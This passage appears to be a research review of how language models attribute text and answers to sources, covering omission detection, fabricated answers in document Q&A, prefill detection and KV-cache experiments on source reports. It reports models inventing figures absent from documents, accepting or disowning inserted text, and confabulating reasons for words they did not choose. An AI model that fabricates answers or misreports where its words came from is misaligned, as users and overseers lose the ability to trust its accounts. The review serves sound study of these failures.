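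Fox and colleagues tested the eight designs without letting the model reason before answering, to match the cost limits of everyday use. The single prompt scored only 0.55 on omissions this way, and 0.67 when the model could reason at length. So the weakest results apply mainly to fast, cheap judges. Two of the designs showed the same gap between additions and omissions with a judge from another model family, although that judge always did some reasoning.

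Human reviewers may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, catching a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

### When finding nothing justifies a "no"

Even if a model searches perfectly, it still has to judge whether the text it searched was complete. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested this judgement separately. All their questions ask about something that the evidence does not mention. The correct answer is "no" if the evidence completely covers what the question asks about, and "unknown" otherwise. If *S(q)* is the scope of the question and *S(E)* the scope of the evidence, the rule is

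$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{no} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete for } S(E) \text{ and } S(q) \subseteq S(E) \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, one question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. An official index of all the conference's papers justifies a "no" if the phrase isn't in it. The top 20 results of a keyword search aren't enough, and a complete index of the main track isn't either, because the question also covers the other tracks.

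The researchers built 2,500 pairs of examples. The question and the listed facts are identical within a pair, and only the information about coverage differs, so that "no" is right for one and "unknown" for the other. A model that always gives the same answer never gets a whole pair right. These are the results when the prompt did not explain the rule:

| Model | Unjustified "no" | Unjustified "unknown" | Balanced accuracy | Both answers in a pair right |
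|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 73.7% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 61.5% | 23.2% |

All three models leaned towards "no". Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised balanced accuracy to between 84% and 90%. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt had a mixed effect. Compared with explaining the rule alone, it cut Qwen's unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised its unjustified "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%.

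Models did worst when they had to judge whether a source was complete from its type alone, without a phrase such as "this is the complete list". Across four main prompts, they correctly answered "no" for at least 82% of complete sources, but correctly answered "unknown" for at most 28% of partial ones. Step-by-step reasoning did not solve this. Min and colleagues also had the models write down what the question covered and what the evidence covered before answering. When the final answer was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence.

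The problem persisted in tests on real conference proceedings. With the rule explained and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "no" for every complete set of titles, but it answered "unknown" for only 28% of the incomplete sets.

The model behind Maren's assistant may be in this position. If the software passes on part of the handbook without a note that there is more, the model has to infer from the form of the text that it has only a part. The same is true when software has cut text from the conversation. The three models that Min and colleagues tested are small or low-cost, and larger models may judge coverage better.

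### Claiming that a document contains something it does not

An assistant can also make the opposite error. If Maren asks how much the handbook offers for travel, and the handbook offers nothing, the assistant may name a sum anyway.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often this happens in 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, generated the documents from a database of made-up facts, so every correct answer was known in advance. Some questions were about things that appear in none of the documents, or about details that a given document lacks, so any specific answer to them had to be invented.

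With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other leading models to 5–7%. The fabrication rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. All 11 models Roig tested at 200,000 tokens exceeded 10%. Maren's handbook would be about 192,000 tokens by OpenAI's page estimate, close to the longest of these settings.

The effect of document length on fabrication varies between models. In the paper that introduced the test, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), GLM-4.6's fabrication rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6% as the documents grew longer, while Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 15.2% at 200,000.

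Developers often set a model to always pick the most probable token, hoping for more factual answers. Roig found that this gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but that most models made up less with some randomness.

A model that is good at finding facts can still invent answers. Given 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 88.3% of questions about single documents but invented answers to 30.4% of the questions that had no answer. Maren could check twenty of the assistant's answers against the handbook, find them all correct, and then receive an invented figure when she asks about a grant that the handbook doesn't list.

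## Telling its own words from someone else's

A model that finds a sentence in its context still has to work out who wrote it. If the assistant guesses that a user's choir has 34 singers and the user then repeats the number, it appears in both their turns. To attribute the number correctly, the model has to find the first mention and check whose turn it is in.

### A memory test with word pairs

Ranjan and colleagues gave models a version of a test that psychologists use for reality monitoring in people. The model receives pairs of words. In half of the pairs, it copies the second word. In the other half, the second word is blank and the model fills in its own. psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task with Feedback*, a tutorial for the software that ran the experiments, pairs "sugar" with "sweet" and "sandpaper" with a blank, which the model in a sample run filled with "abrasive". The model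 also rates how closely the two words are related. It then says whether the second word was "external", meaning supplied, or "internal", meaning its own, and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

The researchers tested six open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 in two sizes (12 and 27 billion parameters), a variant of each trained to run at lower numerical precision, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. None of them was nearly as capable as the best models of 2026.

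In the first experiment, the models were asked about the source of the words either in the same reply or two turns later. All six identified all of their own words, but their accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% of the supplied words right when it answered everything in one reply and 100% when the questions came in separate turns, while the smaller Gemma fell to 47.9% in separate turns.

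Response bias may explain part of the perfect scores, because the answers leaned towards "internal" in eight of the twelve combinations of model and format. The small Gemma had a balanced accuracy of about 74% in separate turns.

Some errors on supplied words started as copying mistakes. In the one-reply format, the small Gemma wrote a different word from the one in the prompt 63% of the time. If it receives "sweet", writes "candy" and then calls the word its own, it is marked wrong, even though "candy" was its own word. It named the right source for all 53 words it copied correctly. In separate turns, it copied 129 words correctly but named the right source for only 53.5% of them, so those errors were in judging the source.

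### The same question after a delay

In the second experiment, the model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs. The researchers then showed it the first word of each pair and asked where the second had come from. The label on the model's replies does not show the source, because the model had copied the supplied words into its replies alongside its own. The only difference is whether the user's message contained the word or a blank.

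| | Supplied words right | Own words right | Average | Answered "external" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% | 68.9% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 49.9% |

Ranjan and colleagues describe the first row as a reversal, with supplied words now easier than the model's own. They connect it with the theory that people's memories of real events carry more sensory detail. The averages support a simpler explanation, which is that the models were biased towards answering "external". Without feedback, they gave that answer 69% of the time, although only half of the words were supplied. A program that ignored the words and answered "external" at that rate would get 69% of supplied words right and 31% of its own. The models scored about 7 points higher on each, so the bias is enough to produce the whole 38-point gap.

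The researchers also calculated a measure called d′ (d-prime), which separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from a preference for one answer:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of a model's own words that it calls its own, *F* is the share of supplied words that it calls its own, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that cannot tell the two kinds apart scores 0. The shorter runs had only five words of each kind, and a short run without mistakes scores about 2.8 after the researchers' correction for perfect scores.

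Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0, while Llama 3.3 averaged 2.0 in the shorter runs and 1.6 in the longer ones. The average accuracy of 57% therefore describes none of them well. Llama 3.3 could usually tell the sources apart and probably accounts for most of the margin above chance. The low-precision version of the larger Gemma answered "external" for all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs.

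### Feedback and confidence

In half of the runs, each new message began with feedback on whether the model's previous answer was right. On average, this removed the bias towards answering "external" and did not change accuracy, but individual models changed in opposite directions. In the shorter runs, Llama 3.3's d′ rose from 2.0 to 2.3, while the small Gemma's fell to −0.95, which means it tended to label its own words as supplied and supplied words as its own.

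Ranjan and colleagues read the negative score as a reversal of the model's answers. It could also come from a simpler habit of repeating whichever answer the feedback last named as correct. In the list shown in the psychscanner tutorial, the right answer changes between consecutive test words seven times out of nine, so a model with this habit would get two or three of the ten words right, for a d′ between about −1.3 and −0.9. The paper describes the order of the pairs as random, so repetition would explain the result only if the study used lists like that one.

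Feedback also made models more likely to miscopy a supplied word, with odds 3.7 times as high as without feedback. Miscopying does not explain the errors models made after a delay, though. Even when they had copied a supplied word correctly, they named its source correctly only 79% of the time without feedback and 53% with it.

In the immediate test, the models were more confident when they were correct. After the delay, their average confidence in right and wrong answers within a run differed by only a thousandth of a point on the six-point scale. Confidence depended mostly on which model was answering.

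Llama 3.3 was an extreme case in the shorter runs with feedback. Its accuracy was highest there, but its confidence was higher on a randomly chosen right answer than on a randomly chosen wrong one only 34% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is partly because the model's confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, feedback improved the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

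### Whether the study phase was still in the context

All this assumes that the model still had the word pairs in its context when it was asked the questions. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in Ollama, a program for running language models locally, and left the context length at its default. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default is about 4,000 tokens on graphics cards with less than 24 gigabytes of memory, 32,000 on cards with 24 to 48, and 256,000 on cards with more. Another Ollama help page gives the default as 4,096 tokens without mentioning hardware. Ranjan and colleagues don't say which version of Ollama or which graphics cards they used.

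When a conversation exceeds the context limit, Ollama 0.5.13 drops the oldest messages, keeps the system messages and the newest message, and records the cut only in a debug log. In this experiment, the oldest messages are the word pairs, so a model that lost them would have to guess between "internal" and "external".

The runs without feedback fit within 4,096 tokens, by a rough count from the paper's prompt templates, so truncation probably does not explain the weak results in those runs. Llama 3.3 also could not have done so well in them without the pairs.

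The runs with feedback and 20 pairs probably exceed 4,096 tokens, so truncation may have affected them if that was the limit. With feedback, Llama 4 improved steadily during the test with 10 pairs and declined sharply with 20. Lost messages could produce that pattern, but so could ordinary trouble with a longer conversation. In the tutorial's sample run, which included feedback, gpt-oss-120b had a context limit of 131,072 tokens and answered all ten delayed questions correctly. One run is little evidence of how often models succeed, but it shows that a model can do the task when the whole conversation is in its context.

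### Text under the wrong label

A prefill is labeled as the model's own output, but someone else wrote it, so a model that relies on the label will report the text as its own. To detect the prefill, the model has to judge from the text whether it would have written those words.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models notice a prefill, which is text that someone else has inserted into their output. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text in one of three places: the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its answer, or a whole earlier answer. Finally, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from a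 prefill. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

Four of the eight models did better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the inserted texts that argued against its preference, depending on where the text was. It never flagged an untouched text, so its balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%. In this test, the model's failure to flag a text was weak evidence that the text was its own. If half of all texts contain an insertion and the model catches 35% of those, 39% of the texts it doesn't flag still contain one (0.65 / 1.65).

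Accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. It fell when the question did not mention prefills, and rose when the question explained in detail how they work or when the model could reason before answering. With the most helpful version, Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the inserted reasoning. Warning models before they continued the text also raised detection, but they also flagged more untouched texts, so some of that gain came from models being more likely to answer "not me" whether or not the text had been changed.

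Style seems to be one of the main cues. Anthropic's models flagged inserted reasoning much more often when another model had reworded it, and less often when it imitated examples of their own answers. Content also mattered. In three of the four models that beat chance, the odds of detection were 1.7 to 3.7 times as high when the text opposed the model's preference as when it supported it.

A model's report about a text can also differ from how the model continues it. When an earlier answer was inserted, Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference without flagging the text in 28% of cases. When the start of an answer was inserted, the model went along with the text and then flagged it, also in 28% of cases. A model may return to its old preference without recognizing that someone else wrote the text, since a model that prefers indie games may say so whoever wrote the previous paragraph.

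### Disowning genuine text

Models did raise false alarms on longer transcripts. Wang and colleagues collected 17,835 transcripts, some of programming work and others of simulated tasks and chats, and asked models whether they had written the assistant's turns. Opus 4.5 did well on the programming transcripts and was near chance on the chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost all of the programming transcripts, including most of the successful ones that it had written.

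Opus 4.6 would have scored nearly full marks on a test made up only of other models' text. The same caution applies to a test in which the assistant's earlier turns described serious misconduct. Opus 4.5 correctly disowned 88% of these transcripts, but the researchers had no genuine examples of such behaviour to compare them with. The model may disown any text in which the assistant behaves badly, whoever wrote it.

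Gemini models and GPT-5.2 claimed successful programming attempts as their own more often than failed ones. They might have been judging whether the work was good enough to be theirs, or they might have taken the question to be about credit and blame.

A flaw in the test software gave Opus 4.5 another cue. When the software reloaded saved conversations, it added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus cited these tags as a reason for saying that the messages were not its own, and removing them changed the results substantially. Opus was right that another model had written the messages, but it would presumably have disowned its own words if they had carried the same tags. More generally, models judge who sent a message partly by its style and formatting.

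Wang and colleagues also tried to hold everything constant except the replaced text. In 2,772 items based on two public collections of conversations, they either left an assistant turn unchanged or replaced it with one from another source. Opus 4.6 scored highest of 14 models, at 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the tested models had not written the original turns either, so the score measures how well a model can spot a turn that does not fit the rest of the conversation. A reader who took no part in the conversation could also do this.

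In the same experiment, models asked only to continue the conversation almost never commented on a replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. If a developer had written part of an answer to Maren, she would probably hear nothing about it unless she asked.

### Lower uncertainty on its own text

Models also respond to their own writing in a way that they do not put into words. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured it with entropy, the spread of a model's probabilities for the next token:

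$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where *p* is the probability of each possible token *v*. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is 0. If two tokens are equally likely, it is 0.69, in units called nats. When Llama 3.1 70B continued its own chat answers, the median was 0.02 nats. On ordinary web pages it was 1.74, about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

Web pages differ from chat answers in many ways, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 questions and then measured each model's entropy while it read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

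The effect comes from post-training, which turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Llama 3.1 70B did not show the effect before post-training. G. and Lindsey tracked the change through successive versions of another model, OLMo-3 32B. After training on example answers, the model's entropy was lower on its own text only when that text had the assistant's label. After further training on people's preferences between answers, it was lower whether the text had the assistant's label, the user's label or no label.

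Part of the explanation is surprise. A token's surprise is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it beforehand, so an unlikely token has a high surprise. The researchers added single tokens to a text, some likely and some unlikely, and measured how much the entropy of the next prediction changed. The relation was roughly a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

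Here *S* is the surprise of the added token, and *H* is the entropy before it, which equals the token's expected surprise. A token more surprising than expected raises the model's uncertainty about what follows, and a less surprising one lowers it. The slope *a* was similar everywhere, but *β* was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat format. In chat format, therefore, entropy dropped even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

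G. and Lindsey then found directions in the network's internal activity that tracked how surprising the latest token had been. Pushing the activity towards higher surprise raised the entropy. A similar push along the directions that tracked entropy itself had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to use its estimate of surprise, though the researchers could not say how that estimate changes the output or what else contributes.

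This can reasonably be called recognition of the model's own text, but only in a limited sense. Low entropy shows that the text is easy for this model to predict, as its own answers usually are, but entropy is also low on famous passages the model has memorised. Like the stored keys and values, it depends on the tokens and their order, not on who wrote them.

### How a model decides that an answer began with a prefill

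G. and Lindsey started from the finding that post-trained models often settle on a topic before they write anything. Asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, such a model picks the same food in most attempts, while the version before post-training picks a wide range of foods. The researchers then started the post-trained model's answer to this prompt with "Haggis is", taken from its own answer to a question about haggis. The model's entropy in the rest of the answer was higher than when the same words followed the haggis question. This held for all eight topics they tried.

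They then told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written, or "prefilled", the start of its answer. The model had to answer the question, examine the answer and finish with a verdict. For five of the eight topics, short prefills reliably led to a verdict of "prefilled", with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99.

To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers edited the KV cache. In one version, the model freely answered the question about any food and would have correctly reported no prefill. Before it gave its verdict, the researchers replaced the stored keys and values of the user's question with those computed for the haggis question. The text of the answer did not change, but the model now reported a prefill. The researchers produced this false alarm for all eight topics, though for some only when they made the switch at certain points.

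The same edit also worked in reverse. The model normally noticed when the researchers inserted "Haggis is" at the start of an answer to the general question. But when they gave it the keys and values of the haggis question, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

Both edits worked even when the researchers made them only after the answer was complete, just as the model began to examine it. So the model made the comparison when it had to give a verdict, using what the cache held at that moment, and did not rely on an earlier record of the prefill.

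G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares a stored intention with the answer. The results of the cache edits alone also fit a simpler account, in which the edits change which question the model appears to have received. Any reader would find an answer about pizza odd if the question were about haggis. But this account doesn't explain why the model objected to haggis in the first place, since haggis is a good answer to a request for any food. To object, the model needed some information about what it would have chosen, or at least about how it would have begun.

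The researchers also checked whether the verdict relies on surprise. They split the effect of each cache edit into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a remainder. The part along those directions did not change the verdict on its own, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore react to text it did not write without reporting it, or report it on other grounds. This may explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found that a text's predictability was a poor guide to whether a small Llama model would claim to have written it.

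The model's own explanation of its verdict is of little help. In one example, it wrote that its opening sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". Its instructions were to look for changes of style, but the cache edits showed that the stored question could decide the verdict. These experiments covered one model and eight short questions, and did not test long conversations.

### A word accepted as intended

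In an earlier paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey asked Claude models for a word that a sentence brought to mind, then prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the answer. When he asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it normally called the word an accident. He also tried to change what the model took to be its intention without changing the text.

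He then repeated the exchange after adding the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared. The model accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated concept did not have this effect. Since the text was identical each time, the model's judgement must have depended on its internal activity as well as on the words.

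That gives the model evidence that an outside reader lacks, but it does not make the report reliable. The altered model claimed a word that somebody else had written, much like the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually turned down.

### Two models with a shared cache

Some systems let one language model read another's KV cache directly instead of exchanging text. Unlike a message with a role marker, a cache has no field identifying its owner. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested whether a model can still tell its own instructions from its partner's.

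Xu gave two copies of the same model different private cards about choosing a delivery service. One copy was told to choose the fastest service, for example, and the other the most reliable. Only the first copy's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let the second copy read the first copy's cache, placed at the same token positions as its own card. The second copy gave the correct surcharge every time, so it had received the information from the first copy's card. But when asked which priority it had been given at the start, it named the first copy's priority in 49% of answers, with both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. It never did this without access to the cache.

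Half is about what we would expect from a model that ignored whose priority was whose. When Xu swapped the two priorities, the models still tended to choose the same one as before, so they were choosing by content. The partner's card named its owner, and rewriting it in the third person made almost no difference. When the partner sent its priority in a signed text message instead, neither model ever mistook that priority for its own.

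Moving the partner's cache to the positions just before the model's own card cut the errors to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. Even in Qwen, the move did not help the model tell which priority belonged to whom. When asked which priority the partner had received, the models answered correctly less often than before. They also could not report the link itself. When asked whether somebody had inserted another participant's memory into theirs, they said yes about as often when Xu had linked a copy of their own memory as when Xu had linked the partner's.

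## Saying whether an answer came from a document or from training

When Maren asked where the €4,000 came from, the assistant replied, "I took that from your document." That reply could mean that a document states or implies the answer (support), that the supporting text was in the context when the model answered (availability), or that the answer depended on the document (use). These don't always occur together, but people rarely separate them when they ask "where did you get that?"

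| Case | Support | Availability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handbook gives €4,000, and the model could not have known the figure otherwise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The handbook gives €4,000 on a page that never reached the model, which knew the figure from an older edition | Yes | No | No |
| The handbook gives €400, and the model misreads it as €4,000 | No | No | Yes |
| A document gives Paris as the capital of France, and the model already knew that | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

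*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Most citation tests check only whether the document supports the statement, which a reader can check by opening the document.

The Paris case is hard because the document or the training alone could have produced the answer. If a tester removes the document, the model still answers "Paris", but it may be relying on its training only because the document is gone. If the tester changes the document to say "Tokyo" and the model answers "Tokyo", this shows that the model follows the document when the two sources conflict, but not what it did when they agreed.

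### Three explanations of a source report

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated how models produce source reports such as "I took that from your document." They started with 155 candidate facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books. For each fact they wrote seven one-sentence documents of four types. With the question "What is the capital of France?", the runs they studied went like this:

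| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers instructed the model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. After the model answered, they asked it to name its source as either "context" or "knowledge". They tested four open-weight models: OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

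They considered three explanations for how the model reports an answer's source. The model might reread the document when asked about the source. It might compare the answer with its own knowledge and conclude that a wrong answer like "Tokyo" must have come from the document. Or it might read a trace that it left in the KV cache while answering. The cache could hold such a trace because the question's keys and values depend on the document before it, so the same question has different keys and values after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow.

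Checking the answer against what the model knows can't fully explain its reports, since "Paris" led to both. But a model could combine this check with rereading, so the researchers edited the cache to test the explanations directly.

### Editing the cache after the answer

In each experiment, the model first answered a question. The researchers then changed only part of the cache before asking the model where its answer came from.

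After the model had read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", the researchers either deleted the document's keys and values or replaced them with those of the sentence about Canada. A model that reread the document would now find no support for its answer, but no report changed in any of the four models. When a model had answered "Paris" from training and the researchers then inserted the sentence about Paris, it still reported "knowledge" every time.

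The models could read the new document, since they quoted it correctly whenever the researchers had replaced a false sentence with an irrelevant one. When the researchers deleted the document and asked Qwen3-32B to repeat it, the model reconstructed the text from its own answer in 26% of cases.

Next, the researchers took two runs with the same answer, "Paris", one with the supporting sentence and one with the sentence about snow. They copied the keys and values of the question and answer from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient). The copied entries fitted because all the documents for a fact had the same number of tokens. The recipient's document and the wording of its question and answer stayed the same.

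Every eligible report changed to match the donor's, in both directions and in all four models. A model whose document was about snow reported "context" when given the donor's cache. Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. The document and the answer stayed the same after the transplant, so comparing them could not have produced the change. The report must have depended on something in the stored keys and values.

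Both results largely held with longer documents. On Wikipedia paragraphs from the DynamicQA dataset, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the donor. After the researchers deleted or replaced a false paragraph, at least 98.4% of "context" reports stayed the same.

Most of the trace seems to be in the question. In three of the models, copying only the question's keys and values changed between 75% and 100% of the reports, while copying only the answer's changed at most 3%. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the answer mattered more in one direction. A large part of the trace therefore exists before the model starts writing its answer. It could still reflect which source the model chose, because the copied part includes the last tokens before the answer, and the model produces the answer's first token by processing them.

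The question mattered less when the answer was false. Copying only the question from a run with an irrelevant document changed 14% of Qwen3-32B's reports about "Tokyo". This may be because an answer that contradicts what the model learned in training is itself a sign that the document supplied it.

### Steering the report

If the trace takes a similar form for different facts, researchers should be able to change a report without copying anything from another run. Afendulev and colleagues computed the average difference between the stored values after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one, and then added it to the cache or subtracted it:

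$$d_\ell^{s} = \operatorname{mean}_i\left(\bar V_{\ell,i}^{\text{true},s} - \bar V_{\ell,i}^{\text{irrelevant},s}\right), \qquad V'_{\ell,t} = V_{\ell,t} \pm \alpha\, d_\ell^{s}$$

Here *V̄* is the value vector in layer *ℓ* for fact *i*, averaged over the stretch *s*, which is either the question or the answer. The second formula changes the value stored for each token *t* in that stretch. When the strength *α* is 1, the change is as large as the average difference. Adding *d* should push the report towards "context", and subtracting it towards "knowledge".

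The researchers tested this on the two smaller models, using kinds of fact they had not used to compute *d*. In one split, for example, they computed *d* from capitals, continents, languages and chemical symbols, and tested it on authors, painters, composers and inventors. The table gives the share of reports that changed, with OLMo-3-7B first and Qwen3-8B second.

| Document | Pushed towards | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 | *α* = 3 |
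|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | context | 42.6% / 4.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Neutral sentence | context | 12.8% / 0% | 88.5% / 2.4% | 100% / 100% |
| False fact | knowledge | 0% / 12.5% | 60.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| True fact | knowledge | 0% / 0% | 46.6% / 96.6% | 98.9% / 100% |

Random changes of the same size altered at most 1.1% of reports at these strengths.

Since steering often needed two or three times the natural difference, it might have forced the report in a way that never happens in ordinary use. A further experiment addresses this worry. The researchers copied the donor's question and answer as before, but put back the recipient's own component along the steering direction. For a value vector, this gives

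$$v' = v_D - \langle v_D, u\rangle u + \langle v_R, u\rangle u$$

where *v_D* and *v_R* are the donor's and recipient's vectors, *u* is the steering direction scaled to length one, and ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* extends along *u*. They made a similar change to the keys. The transplant then changed only 1.1% of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's. When they copied only these components and nothing else, 97.9% and 100% of the reports changed, without any amplification. On these pairs of runs, then, a small part of the difference between the two caches accounts for nearly all of the effect.

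Applying the direction at *α* = 2 while the model was reading the question and answering also often changed the answer itself, even though the model's instructions were to do the opposite. Pushing towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's value to the one from training. Pushing towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's the other way. Random changes switched at most 4.1% of answers, except that they switched 24% of OLMo's towards the document.

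### What the trace might record

The results of 100% do not mean that source reports are always right, because Afendulev and colleagues discarded runs in which the answer or the report was not the expected one before editing anything. At least 92% of runs passed in every condition except one, where OLMo-3-7B often refused to answer. In the Paris case, the expected report was "context", although nobody had established that the model used the sentence. The experiments also used only one wording of the source question and dialogues of under 300 tokens.

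The trace might record that a supporting document was available, that the model used it, or both. In the main comparison, one document gives the answer and the other does not, so availability and use change together. To separate them, the researchers kept the same false document and varied the instructions. One version told the model to follow the document, while the other warned that the document might be wrong and told the model to favour its memory. They computed a new direction from the difference between the two versions, after subtracting the effect the instructions had with an irrelevant document.

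Applying this direction to the answer's values at *α* = 3 changed all of Qwen's "context" reports about false documents to "knowledge", and 72% of OLMo's. The reverse rarely worked on Qwen, with only 2.5% of runs with an irrelevant document producing a "context" report. The answers also differed between the two instructions, so the direction may partly capture the difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris". Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not isolate use of the document.

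The trace may not survive when ordinary software removes a document either. The researchers removed the document from the cache but kept the keys and values that the model had computed after reading it. If a product drops a document and sends the remaining text as a new request, the model recomputes the keys and values for the question and answer without the document. The report could then change, even though removing the document from the cache did not change it.

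### Reading the source without asking the model

Researchers can also try to identify an answer's source directly from the model's internal activity. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input, on answers whose source they already know.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) built a dataset, AttriWiki, from Wikipedia passages. For each name in a passage, they first tested whether the model could produce it without the passage. If it could, they removed the name so that the model had to recall it; otherwise they left it in so that the model had to read it. They then had the model complete a sentence that called for the name.

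The probes reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two sources. On two other datasets, a simpler probe of the same kind, used without retraining, correctly labelled at least 94% of answers that the model had to read from a passage and at least 96% of answers that it had to recall. The wording of the passages partly indicated the source, but classifiers given only the text scored no more than 0.68.

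In AttriWiki, the name was in the context whenever the model had to read it and absent whenever the model had to recall it, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the answer appeared in the text. Boer and colleagues tried several variations to see what their probe was detecting. When they paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages, the probe labelled 92% of the answers as recalled, so it was not just detecting that a passage was present. But when the unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's exact words, the probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's score fell nearly to chance.

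Boer and colleagues also tested the Paris case, with questions that the models could answer from either source. The probe labelled 87.1% of these answers as coming from the context. They take this as evidence that the probe does not merely detect whether the model knows the fact, and the result supports that. It is weaker evidence that the models used the passage, since the passage also contained the answer every time.

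The probe may still be useful for flagging likely errors. In tests where only one source could supply the right answer, errors were more common when the probe indicated that the model had used the other source. They rose by up to about 70% when the model relied on an irrelevant passage instead of its memory, and by about 30% when it relied on its memory instead of the passage.

### Computational Reality Monitoring

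A similar method borrows its name from the psychology of memory. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, call it Computational Reality Monitoring. They run a model with and without a passage in its context, and compare its internal activity in the two cases. For each layer they compute

$$\text{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\, v_\ell \rangle$$

where *h^c* and *h^0* are the internal activity with and without the passage, and *v* is the main direction in which the two tend to differ. A classifier then combines the results from different layers.

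The researchers trained this classifier to tell whether a passage had probably been in the model's training data. They used 250 passages of 128 tokens, half from Wikipedia before March 2017 and half from after February 2018, and counted the older ones as training data. Across nine models, the classifier had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.95. AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen older passage above a randomly chosen newer one, so guessing would give 0.5. Methods based on how predictable the passage was had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60.

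This does not tell us which source an answer used. A model may have seen a passage in training and still read the answer from the copy in its context. It may also answer a question about a new passage from memory, because other texts in its training data contained the same fact. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say that their method "does not certify source use for individual generations". The classifier had no examples labeled with the source the model used, because nobody recorded it.

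Even the evidence about training data is uncertain. The nine models date from 2024, so they may well have been trained on many of the newer passages too, and the classifier may be detecting how old a passage is. The classifier performed at chance on another dataset, MIMIR. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because MIMIR's two groups of texts come from different kinds of source, but that would normally make them easier to tell apart.

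### Removing passages to measure their effect

To check a model's citations or its reports of where an answer came from, researchers need a separate measure of what affected the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) do this in *ContextCite* by removing parts of the context. They call the result contributive attribution, which identifies text that led the model to make a statement, whereas corroborative attribution identifies text that supports the statement. When a model misreads a sentence, that sentence contributes to the answer without supporting it.

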